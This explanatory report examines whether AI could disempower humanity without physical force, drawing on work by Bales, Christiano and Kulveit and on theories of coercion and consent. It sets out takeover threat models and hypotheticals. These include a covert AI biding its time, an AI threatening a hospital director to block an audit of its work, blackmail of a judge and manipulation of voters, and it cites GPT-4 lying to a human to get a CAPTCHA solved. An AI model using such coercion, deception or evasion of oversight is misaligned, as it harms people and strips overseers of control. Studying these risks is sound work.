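# Whether AI could disempower humanity through persuasion, economic leverage and institutional capture, without physical force

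## What disempowerment means and how the argument runs

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two broad outcomes. In one, AI systems cause the death of every human being. In the other, which they call human disempowerment, people survive but lose any real say in how their civilisation develops. Some researchers argue that AI systems could disempower humanity without the familiar conquest by hijacked weapons or robot armies. The systems could instead change what people believe, own what people depend on and steer the institutions that people obey. This report examines whether those means would be enough.

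Suppose that, over twenty or thirty years, firms hand their hiring, purchasing and investment to AI systems because those that do outcompete those that don't. Governments use AI systems to draft budgets and statutes. Citizens ask AI assistants which candidate would serve them best. Elections still take place, courts still sit, and most people are richer than their parents were. Then a parliament tries to return control of the electricity grid and the tax system to human officials. No official knows how to run either. The companies that own the systems warn, correctly, that this would cause a recession. Voters consult their assistants and turn against the plan, and parliament drops it. Humans no longer decide much of importance, even though nobody has attacked anyone or broken a law.

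### Three senses of the word

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three conditions that people might mean by "disempowerment".

*Domination* is being under someone's illegitimate power. An AI system that answered to nobody and could cut any citizen off from the payment network would dominate those citizens. On one view, it would do so even if it never cut anyone off, because power over others is an ability. Power over others can also be legitimate. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good.

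*Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, which includes finding food and shelter and forming friendships. AI-run companies would incapacitate ordinary people, without giving them orders, if they outbid households for land and energy until those people could no longer afford homes.

*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales imagines that humans run a flourishing society on Earth and keep most of the planet's resources, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People might live excellent lives, but they would have no say in almost everything that happened afterwards. Bales leaves it partly open whether this would count as disempowerment.

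Disempowerment here means lasting disenfranchisement that people survive. A parliament that cannot take back control of its tax system is losing the same thing on a smaller scale, so the loss need not involve a galaxy.

This definition does not clearly cover an AI system that shapes what people believe and want, so that they freely steer civilisation toward its goals. Bales says this is not strictly disenfranchisement, because human choices still decide the outcome, though he thinks it raises similar issues. People's beliefs always have outside sources, such as newspapers, and this alone does not disempower them. It seems reasonable to call the AI system's influence disempowering when it could have produced the opposite choice just as easily, because people's own judgement then makes no difference to the result. When its influence is weaker than that, disempowerment is a matter of degree.

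### Power over people and power to do things

Bales argues that the inference from AI systems gaining power to humans losing it confuses two meanings of "power". *Power over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not do, while *power to* do things is the capacity to carry out a wide range of actions. Domination requires someone who is dominated, so it always has a loser, but a gain in power to do things can leave nobody worse off. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and her patients can do more too.

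The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns the power to do things. On this reasoning, called the instrumental convergence thesis, systems that choose their actions to promote a goal will tend to acquire money, computers and technology, because these help with almost any goal. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), one of the most detailed statements of the worry, defines power this way, as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. This definition doesn't imply that anyone else ends up with less. For example, an AI system that makes a fortune from a new battery has gained power, but humans may have lost none.

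Bales describes two ways to repair the inference. An AI system might seek control of people because their labour is useful to it, or because they might otherwise switch it off or build a rival. These motives hold only within a range of ability that he calls the Goldilocks zone. A system below that range could not control people, and a system far above it would have little use for their work and little to fear from their resistance. He thinks it is possible that no system would ever fall within the range.

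The other way to repair the argument is to appeal to resources. Land, energy and minerals are limited, and anyone who changes the physical world changes it for everyone. How much humans would lose depends on the scope of an AI system's goals. A system that only has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs very little. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could find a use for nearly everything. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will come to have such unlimited goals.

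### Three processes that can lead there

In a *deliberate AI takeover*, AI systems seize power to achieve goals of their own. Intent distinguishes this process from others more than speed does. The takeover need not be sudden, though people often imagine it that way. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a machine that does not age might do better by acting patiently and covertly.

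In a *human seizure of power*, a person or group uses AI to take power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists this separately from AI takeover and calls it human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence. Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), set three conditions for the extreme form. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This would disempower nearly everyone, but on Bales's definition it would not disenfranchise humanity, because even a dictator's whims are a form of human influence.

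That distinction may not hold for long, since a ruler or owner who relies on AI for information may have only nominal control. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes investors who try to use their profits to change the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into believing they have done so.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose influence without anyone planning it. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests, they argue, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. As AI replaces that work, each firm or ministry has good reasons of its own to go along, and people gradually lose influence. They distinguish a *relative* form, in which people stay prosperous while their share of economic influence shrinks, from an *absolute* form,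 in which people struggle to meet basic needs. In Bales's terms, relative disempowerment is disenfranchisement, and the absolute form adds incapacitation.

One of the three processes can lead to another. Firms may hand decisions to AI for ordinary commercial reasons and so create the conditions in which a small group, or the AI systems themselves, can deliberately take control.

### The argument in five premises

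The argument for disempowerment is harder to complete without force, as Bales recognises. He observes that nations often benefit from one another's labour through trade, because war harms even the winner. If an AI system attacked people, they would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled. Peaceful exchange might therefore suit the system better, and it need not disempower anyone. Bales allows that AI systems might use "economic levers and social manipulation" to gain power over people, and he notes that critics say the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, or China's Belt and Road lending, already work in this way. But he says that this kind of argument needs more steps.

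1. Humanity can lose its influence over civilisation without anyone dying.
2. Rule over people rests on their cooperation: soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers have to do their part.
3. Persuasion, wealth and lawful authority can obtain enough of that cooperation.
4. Whoever gains power by these means can keep it.
5. Persuasion, wealth and lawful authority cannot kill every human being.

AI systems would therefore need far less physical capability (weapons, robots and machinery under their own command) to disempower humanity than to exterminate it.

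The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it does not rule out later deaths. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could plausibly follow disempowerment, because human flourishing takes substantial resources and a powerless humanity might not secure them. Bales adds that people who care whether humanity survives make many of today's decisions, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard. Other writers do not separate disempowerment from extinction. Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as his example.

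The way rulers have had to govern supports the claim about cooperation. Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have always relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn against them. They also expect AI to weaken that dependence by doing those people's work. This creates a difficulty for the argument. An AI ruler that still needs people is vulnerable if they withdraw their help, but one that doesn't must have machines to do the physical work, which again raises the level of physical capability required.

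An objection from Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, bears on the premise about persuasion, wealth and law. He is responding to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system given the task of making paperclips converts all matter into them. Walsh, as Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* reported in September 2026, thinks this scenario mistakes intelligence for power, since even a very capable system would face planning permission, lawsuits and public anger. This is a good objection to an AI system that tries to remake the planet against everyone's wishes, but it is weaker here, where the argument is that AI systems could win the cooperation of officials, judges and voters. The disagreement is therefore about how many of these people AI systems could win over, and how reliably. Court orders also ultimately depend on police, and it is debatable whether force that human police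 use on an AI system's behalf should count as the AI's.

Christiano gave a reason to think that such power could last when he described, on the podcast AXRP (2021), a world in which people have delegated their work to something like a hundred billion AI workers. Humans could not reverse this, he said, because almost everyone doing anything would by then be an AI system that did not want them to. His reasoning assumes a very large and broadly united AI workforce, so it gives little reason to think that a small number of AI systems could keep power they held through persuasion alone.

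The premise about extermination looks the safest, but one scenario clearly challenges it. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* mentions, among the scenarios that researchers have proposed, an AI system that tricks two nuclear powers into war. The AI would need no weapons of its own, so the premise depends on whether such a war could kill everybody.

Even if all five premises hold, they show only what AI systems could do, not whether any would try. Dung addresses the second question by arguing that people will build AI capable of disempowering humanity, that making such AI safe is a hard technical problem, and that disempowerment would be useful for most goals a badly directed system might have. Bales, by contrast, guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, and he considers the existing arguments for radical disempowerment speculative.

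### How the idea developed

Early discussions mostly treated persuasion and money as preparation for something more violent. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named six abilities that would matter most to an AI system seeking to control the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group that year, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help the system escape human control and win support, and economic productivity would pay for the takeover. Bostrom counted an ability only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In his scenario, the system prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, then acts openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition.

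The reading group had already had a version of the dispute over Walsh's objection. One participant suggested that a share-trading AI might gather a large part of the world's wealth and give its masters dangerous power. Another replied that the world would sooner close its stock markets permanently and make traders sign for their purchases on paper than tolerate such dominance.

Five years later Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* to challenge the picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. The first half describes a slow failure, which he called "going out with a whimper". AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that people can easily measure, such as profit or a fall in reported crime, but less good at pursuing what people actually care about. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over events, and there may be no single moment at which everyone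 agrees that something has gone wrong. The second half concerns AI systems that seek influence, make themselves useful until society depends on them, and then stop behaving as intended during a crisis. Christiano thought this could also happen without any visible catastrophe. Military leaders might issue an order and find it ignored, and he wrote that "similar bloodless revolutions" were possible if AI systems worked legally or through manipulation and deception.

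Later, more formal work also included persuasion. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith asks whether, by 2070, people will be able to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as persuasion, political strategy, scientific research and engineering. More recently, TakeOverBench, a website that tracks the growth of dangerous AI capabilities, has included a takeover scenario called *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*.

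In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that humanity could lose control even if no AI system sought power in a coordinated way, so their argument no longer relied on any element of conquest. They published a version that year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In 2026, Stead and Hobbs examined the people who might hold the resulting power.

The idea reached a general audience that autumn. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and newspapers tried to explain his fears. Most of the coverage was about extinction, but Hindustan Times also described "enfeeblement", in which people give up control to machines until they can no longer define or even understand their own destiny. On 19 October CBS News ran *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which was entirely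 about gradual disempowerment and quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

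## What counts as physical force, and whether force used by human helpers counts

The claim that AI systems could disempower humanity without physical force is ambiguous. Suppose an AI-run property company wins a court order against its tenants, and police officers carry them out of the building. The officers touched the tenants, but the company's software did not. Whether the company got the building without physical force depends on what counts as force, and on whether force counts when a human uses it on an AI system's behalf.

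### Force, threats and coercion

The philosopher Scott Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, uses "force" for physical means of moving, invading or constraining a human body, and "violence" for force used on purpose to injure, disable or hurt. Force can be welcome, as when a paramedic lifts a patient onto a stretcher, so only unwanted force matters here. Anderson's definitions are too narrow for this report because they leave out damage to property. Someone who blows up the only bridge to an island confines the islanders just as locking them in would. *Physical force* here means acting on people's bodies or physical surroundings against their will, by violence, confinement or destruction.

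Using force in this sense doesn't have to take strength. In *Delligatti v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier case's example of a person who sprinkles poison into a victim's drink. The poisoner uses force because he knowingly employs the poison as a device to cause physical harm, even if he tricks the victim into drinking it. The Court was interpreting criminal statutes, and its reading need not settle what the word means elsewhere. But by the same reasoning, an AI system that knowingly told a nurse to give a fatal dose would be using physical force, even though it had only sent a message.

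A *threat* is a statement that the speaker will harm someone's interests unless that person complies with a demand. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) put threats at the centre of the subject and influenced most later work on it. On his analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives in simplified form, P coerces Q if and only if six things are true:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing some action A.
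2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Suppose an AI system handles a hospital's payments and tells the director that it will stop paying the suppliers if she orders an audit of its work. She believes it and, partly for that reason, orders no audit. All six conditions hold, so the system has coerced her, though nobody has used or threatened physical force. If she orders the audit anyway, the fifth condition fails, and on Nozick's analysis the system has only attempted coercion.

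Nozick's analysis excludes direct force, because a guard who drags a prisoner into a cell does not influence the prisoner's choice. Anderson thinks this omits the clearest cases of coercion. On his "enforcement approach", coercion is the use of power to determine what another person will do or, more often, will not do, and its main examples are arrest and imprisonment. Threats work because someone can usually carry them out. He imagines a man who demands $50 from a car owner and threatens to smash her car with a sledgehammer if she refuses. Whether this coerces her depends on whether she could lock the car in a garage, disarm the man, retaliate or call the police, and on what he would lose by smashing it. The same questions apply to an AI system without machines of its own. The hospital director has little to fear if she can pay the suppliers from another account and replace the software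 by Friday.

*Coercion* here covers both direct force and threats that leave people no reasonable choice but to comply. The "no reasonable choice" test comes from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. A threat can be coercive without being physical, so an AI system that took power without physical force might still have used coercion.

### Incentives, manipulation and authority

An *incentive* is an offer that makes an action more attractive. Threats and offers can be hard to tell apart because both can take the form "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A". The usual test compares the proposal with a baseline, which is how things would otherwise go. A threat leaves people worse off than the baseline if they refuse, and an offer doesn't.

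Nozick saw that the baseline can be ambiguous. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat one another. Nozick resolved the conflict by using the baseline that the person receiving the proposal would prefer.

Similar conflicts could arise once people depend on AI systems. Suppose an AI-run utility has supplied a town with cheap electricity for ten years and now says it will continue only if it can run the water supply too. Residents would see this as a threat because they expected the cheap electricity to continue. Under a moral baseline, it is an offer if they had no right to that electricity. The philosopher David Zimmerman would also ask whether the utility was keeping them from something better. His example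 is an employer who offers a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building boats to leave. A utility that had bought and closed every rival power station would be much like that employer.

There is less agreement about *manipulation*. Philosophers usually distinguish it from coercion and from rational persuasion, which works by giving people reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure too weak to be coercive. Each account misses some cases. Nagging is obvious to its target and involves no trickery, while a misleading chart puts no pressure on anyone. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that either deception or playing on someone's weakness is enough, and it seems best to follow him in allowing more than one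 kind. Manipulation here means influencing people by trickery, or by pressure that falls short of coercion.

Joseph Raz argued that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation perverts the way that person chooses among them. A president who receives forged intelligence about a coming rebellion has the same options as before, but she is now likely to choose badly. The boundaries are still gradual. Joel Feinberg placed ways of getting people to act on a single scale, from compulsion to simple requests, and put the line between forcing people and merely getting them to act somewhere around manipulation or persuasion.

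These definitions were written for humans, and many of them mention intentions, which AI systems may or may not have. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by defining deception through behaviour. A system deceives if it systematically produces false beliefs in people as a means to some outcome other than the truth, whether or not it literally has beliefs or goals. The test is whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human. The same test works for coercion and manipulation, so we can ask whether machines could coerce people without first settling whether they have minds.

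*Authority* is a recognised right to tell others what to do. A clerk who processes a permit because the minister signed it is responding to authority, even if she thinks the permit unwise and fears no punishment for refusing. Philosophers disagree about how closely authority depends on force. In *Authority and Coercion*, Ripstein describes a dominant tradition in which philosophers ask first what laws a state may make, and second whether it may punish people to secure compliance. He prefers an approach he finds in Kant, which justifies both the state's commands and its use of force on the same ground, that without them arbitrary force by individuals would prevail even if everyone acted in good faith.

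### Two readings and eight cases

A *proxy* is a human who acts for an AI system. Proxies may take its money, believe its arguments, fall for its lies, give in to its threats or follow lawful orders.

On the *strict reading*, an outcome happens without physical force only if nobody uses or threatens force to cause or maintain it. On the *proxy reading*, an outcome still qualifies if humans use force on the AI's behalf, as long as the AI itself does not command weapons or robots. The eight cases below show how much the two readings differ.

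| What the AI system does | How it gets its way | Without force on the strict reading? | Without force on the proxy reading? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays a man to attack a regulator | Incentive | No | Yes |
| Wins a court order that police enforce | Authority | No | Yes |
| Persuades a president to call out troops | Persuasion or manipulation | No, if the troops use or threaten force | Yes |
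| Blackmails a judge over a secret | Non-physical threat | Usually | Yes |
| Freezes its opponents' bank accounts | Control of something they depend on | Only while nobody enforces the exclusion physically | Yes |
| Cuts a city's electricity by a cyberattack | Direct action on physical surroundings | No | No |
| Wins a free vote that grants it authority | Persuasion, then authority | Yes, until someone enforces the result | Yes |
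| Takes control while soldiers stand by | Inaction by those who could resist | Yes, if nobody else uses or threatens force | Yes |

The attacker, the police and the troops are the easy cases, since humans use or threaten force and the AI needs no machines. Blackmail is harder to classify. If the judge fears only embarrassment, nobody has threatened force, but if the secret could send her to prison or expose her to a violent mob, the blackmailer is relying on force that others would use. Anderson makes a related distinction based on why the victim is vulnerable. Blackmail over someone's ancestry or homosexuality, in a society where exposure would be dangerous, resembles the central cases of coercion. He thinks blackmail over the victim's own misconduct is different, and arguably less important, because the victim helped to create the blackmailer's power.

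Anderson treats exclusion from banking and credit as a possible form of coercion, especially when a few institutions control access and act together. Freezing a bank account seems entirely non-physical, but he explains that such power usually depends on physical force. If an edict cut a person off from food, she could take some unless someone stopped her. Once police protect property, a bank can do great harm by closing an account. The AI's opponents could go hungry without any contact with the police, but only because they expect the police to stop them if they take food without paying. That expectation matters on the strict reading, which treats a threat of force the same as its use.

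The cyberattack is the only case that fails both readings. In December 2015 hackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine's electricity network and left roughly 225,000 customers without power for several hours. An AI system that did the same would own no robots, but the breakers would be machines moving at its command. Anderson's narrower definition would count this as force only if it affected somebody's body, for instance by stopping a ventilator, whereas the statute in *Delligatti* also covers force against property. The definition used here includes attacks on people's surroundings, and on the proxy reading the hijacked machinery is a weapon that the AI system commands.

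An AI-run utility could also cause a blackout by refusing to sell electricity. That would ordinarily be *leverage*, meaning the ability to change what others do because they would lose something they depend on if they refused. But it can count as physical force if the AI knows that people will die. In *Delligatti* the U.S. Supreme Court held, with two justices dissenting, that someone who deliberately causes injury or death uses physical force even when he does so by failing to act, as when parents starve a child by refusing to provide food. The rule applies only where there is a legal duty to act, so it would cover a utility that had a duty to supply a hospital and deliberately let its patients die, but not a shop that declined to serve a customer.

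Inaction also makes the case of the soldiers hard to classify. Nobody has used force if they stay in barracks while officials peacefully hand over their offices, but if a mob beats the officials while the soldiers stay there, the mob has used force. Soldiers can also threaten people just by being present. Anderson observes that a large man and a small, unarmed woman can deal with each other as equals while he gives real assurance that he won't use his strength, but not once he indicates that he might. Similarly, armed soldiers outside parliament may be there to protect the members or to frighten them, and the members' votes may depend on which they believe.

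A vote to put an AI system in power seems the clearest case of disempowerment without force, but it may not be voluntary in the ordinary sense. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. An AI system might win its vote by feeding each citizen a different false story. No one would have used force, but it would be odd to say that the citizens had freely chosen their new ruler. If force used by human officials counts, even an honest vote avoids force only for a time. Some of those who lost will refuse to pay taxes to the new authority, and officials will then have to let them off or send someone to collect.

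No existing government would satisfy the strict reading, since all of them enforce their laws. A looser reading might count only force used to overthrow the old order. This would leave out routine policing, which the AI system's control may depend on. If it lawfully owned the power stations, police enforcing ordinary trespass law would keep everyone else out of them.

### Does a proxy's force count?

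One reason to count force used by human helpers is that it affects the victim in the same way. Evicted tenants lose their homes whether a robot or a constable carries them out. If force matters morally because of what it does to people, it would be strange to say that an AI system used no force because it hired people to use it.

The link between law and force gives a further reason. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen held that force distinguishes law from other social orders, because officials carry out legal decisions even against a person's will and, if he resists, by physical means. On this view, an AI system that governed through statutes and contracts would be governing indirectly by force. Anderson argues that a bluffer can succeed without the power he claims, because his victims know what people like him have done to others who refused. Anderson calls him a free rider on the "commons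 of enforcement powers". Similarly, an AI-run landlord that writes to its tenants relies on their knowledge of what bailiffs have done to other people.

This second reason proves less than it seems to. Most people who receive such a letter never meet a bailiff, and many would obey the law anyway. Anderson accepts this, but holds that a law against murder is coercive even if everyone who obeys it would have done so without the penalty. Whether a law is coercive is therefore a separate question from why people follow it. Someone could accept that all law is coercive and still expect force to contribute very little to an AI system's rise to power.

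The case for treating force used by human helpers as non-physical is that forecasters want to know which abilities an AI system needs before it becomes dangerous. To evict tenants with robots, it would need machines that could climb stairs, overpower a struggling adult without killing him and withstand a crowd. If it relied on the police instead, it would need a lease, a competent lawyer and a judge who followed the law. The tenants suffer the same force either way, but eviction by police might be possible many years earlier.

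People already act for machines in small ways. Park and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, got a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to be a person with a vision disability. Solving a puzzle is far less serious than arresting a regulator, and the example does not show how many people would carry out violence for a machine. It does illustrate why the forecaster cares about proxies, since the system used a lie to get a person to do what it could not do itself.

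This way of counting can hide the weakness of a ruler who still depends on people. Unlike a robot that works properly, a constable can refuse, take a bribe from the other side or tell a journalist.

### To whom the force belongs

Criminal lawyers have long had to decide how to treat people who get others to commit their crimes. In 2014 Salvatore Delligatti, an associate of the Genovese crime family, agreed to kill a suspected police informant. He recruited members of a street gang and gave them a car and a loaded revolver. Police arrested the gang on their way to the killing, and a court sentenced Delligatti to 25 years in prison, though he had not gone with them. The Supreme Court's ruling doesn't settle whose force it would have been, because the justices considered how the law defined his offence, not what he had actually done. But the outcome matches what most people would think, which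 is that someone who sends a gunman is still responsible. The gunman is responsible too, because he knew what he was doing.

The legal position changes if the helper doesn't know they are helping to commit a crime. In an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where her own young child found it and gave some to the baby, who died. The court convicted the mother of murder. Lawyers call the child an "innocent agent", someone through whom the guilty person acts, much as she might through a tool. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, likewise covers crimes that a person commits through another, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible.

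*Command responsibility* is a different rule. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control, even without ordering them, if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. An adviser whose suggestions the army is free to ignore lacks that control, so would not be responsible under this rule.

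Together these doctrines suggest that force is more attributable to an AI system when its proxies know less and have less freedom to refuse. If the system forges evidence of a coup and a president sends troops against innocent people, she is much like the child with the bottle, though a president has a duty to check. If it gives her accurate information and good arguments, the decision is hers. Police who evict tenants under a valid order use the state's force, and the landlord would not be charged with assault for winning the case, but it would be different if he had invented the debt. A system that controlled an army's pay, communications and promotions might resemble a commander, even if every general believed that he was acting independently.

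An AI system is not a legal person, so no court could convict one today. The doctrines are useful here only as careful thinking about responsibility. They show that the question of blame and the forecaster's question can have different answers. Delligatti was responsible for the planned killing even though he needed no skill with a gun. Similarly, an AI system might be fully responsible for violence it had no physical means of committing.

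If an AI system took power through paid attackers or obedient police, the takeover would involve force, and much of that force might be attributable to the system. Describing it as a takeover "without force" would therefore be inaccurate. It would be fair to say that the system needed little physical capability of its own, and the comparison with extermination depends on that claim.

### The consistency rule

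That comparison has to treat human proxies the same way for disempowerment and extermination. If an AI needs no physical capability to persuade a president to send troops into the streets, it also needs none to persuade a president to launch nuclear missiles or to pay a laboratory technician to grow a dangerous virus.

This rule is easy to break without noticing. Someone asked what an AI system would need in order to rule may think of bribed officials and loyal police. Asked what it would need in order to kill everyone, they may think of drones and automated factories. Disempowerment then seems to need far less machinery, partly because they let the system use human helpers only in the first case.

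The rule leaves two consistent versions of the argument. On the strict reading, it is almost true by definition that AI systems could not exterminate humanity without force, since killing people against their will is a use of force. But the premises about gaining and keeping power become harder to defend, because nobody could use force to maintain the new order, even to evict a tenant. On the proxy reading, gaining and keeping power becomes much easier, but the premise about extermination becomes a factual claim about what human helpers could do, including those who had no idea what they were helping with.

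## Why ruling people depends on their cooperation

An AI system with no machines of its own can use force only through police officers, soldiers or hired attackers, and any of them might refuse. Many political theorists have argued that every ruler is in the same position. A king cannot personally collect a whole country's taxes or guard its borders, so he relies on people who could stop helping him. The premise that rulers depend on the cooperation of the people they rule comes from this tradition, which scholars often call the consent theory of power.

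### Why the many obey the few

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in France around 1550, Étienne de La Boétie asked why so many towns and nations put up with a single tyrant. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he relies on his subjects to spy on and beat one another. They don't need to attack him, La Boétie wrote, because if they stop serving him he will fall like a huge statue that has lost its pedestal. He made an exception for nations that lose a war, because their people obey a stronger enemy.

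La Boétie thought some people supported a tyrant more than others. In his account, five or six people have the tyrant's ear, and six hundred profit under them. Those six hundred promote six thousand more, who govern provinces or handle money, and so on until millions have something to gain. He thought palace guards were mostly for show, and claimed that guards had killed more Roman emperors than they had saved. He also thought habit kept people obedient, because the first generation submits when it has to, but people born into subjection take it as natural and do willingly what their parents were forced to do.

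Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar conclusion in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that the governed always have more force than their governors, so governors have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true even of military despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his soldiers, the Mamluks, by their opinions. Hume thought governments rested mainly on the opinions that the government benefits people generally, that the rulers have a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property.

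Fear seems to be missing from that list, but Hume argued that it is secondary. One man can physically hurt only the few people within his reach. A whole country can fear him only because people believe that others will carry out his orders. So a person may obey without thinking that the ruler has any right to rule, because of what they guess everyone else will do.

### Legitimacy and violence

In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims the sole right to use physical force within a territory, or to allow others to use it. People may accept its rule as legitimate because of tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader, or belief in the legality of its rules and the competence of those who apply them. Weber added that fear and the hope of reward also strongly influence obedience. Of the three grounds for legitimacy,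 legality would probably be the easiest for an AI system to use, since people already obey tax offices without being devoted to the officials who run them.

Rulers also have to keep their officials loyal. They do this with salaries and social honour, and Weber thought officials ultimately stayed loyal because they feared losing these. He contrasted modern officials with feudal vassals, who paid for the administration of their own districts and supplied their own equipment for war. A vassal with his own soldiers could defy his lord, but a modern official owns neither the money she pays out nor the building she works in, so she is much easier to replace. A modern state needs its officials as a group, but whoever controls their pay and appointments has a lot of power over each of them.

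In *On Violence*, Hannah Arendt (1969) objected to the common view, which she also found in Weber, that violence is the most extreme form of power. She defined *power* as people's ability to act together, which belongs to a group and lasts only while the group stays together. *Violence* depends on weapons and other implements, so a few people can use it against many. She accepted that the two usually appear together and that violence can destroy power, but denied that it can create power. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, she wrote, but this helps them only while soldiers are prepared to fire. In the Hungarian revolution, for example, the weapons changed hands within hours.

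This disagreement is partly about words, since Weber would not have denied that a state needs obedient soldiers, and Arendt did not deny that frightened people obey. They differ more on whether a government that has lost its supporters can survive by force alone. Arendt thought no government had ever relied exclusively on violence, because even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers.

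### What people can refuse, and what they never think of refusing

Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, turned the consent theory into practical advice in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He listed six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who help, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources such as money and transport, and sanctions (the punishments a ruler can impose). Even sanctions require people to make arrests and run prisons. Because subjects provide all six sources, they can also withhold them.

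People sometimes withdraw their cooperation without planning to. Arendt describes a New York subway train whose doors failed. Transit officials asked the passengers to get off, but they refused, and the line shut down for four hours, affecting more than fifty thousand people.

Those passengers knew they didn't want to get off, but the British political theorist Steven Lukes was interested in people who never form the wish to refuse. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he distinguished three dimensions of power. For example, the owner of a factory that pollutes a town has *one-dimensional* power if the council sides with him when residents openly object to the smoke. He has *two-dimensional* power if he can keep the smoke off the council's agenda. He has *three-dimensional* power if he can shape what residents want, so that they see smoke as a sign of prosperity and never object.

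Three-dimensional power is hard to tell from ordinary contentment. Lukes appealed to people's real interests, which they might recognise if they could choose more freely, but this requires an outsider to judge what those interests are. Arendt doubted that anyone could have this kind of power in a free society. She thought that torture, starvation and organised misinformation could manipulate people, but that television and advertising could not. She was writing about media that sent everyone the same message, so her view may not hold for an AI assistant that talks to each person separately. If three-dimensional power does work, being able to withdraw cooperation does little to protect people, because they don't withdraw it from arrangements they like.

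### A hundred people in a square

People who want to refuse may still hesitate to be first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much this hesitation can matter. His main example is a riot, though he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and other choices that depend on how many people have already made them. A person's *threshold* is the number, or proportion, of others who must join before that person will. Someone with little to lose has a low threshold, but most people have higher ones, partly because the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

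Imagine 100 people in a square, each with a threshold: the number of people who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. Two people are now rioting, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2. The riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

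If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a single troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

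The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the proportion of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the proportion who have joined by round t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops when F(r) = r, because nobody still waiting has seen enough people join. In the altered crowd this happens at 1 percent, because only one of the hundred people has a threshold of 1 or lower.

Real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced, so Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is below roughly 12.2, at most about six people riot. Just above that, nearly 100 do, so again two very similar crowds can behave very differently.

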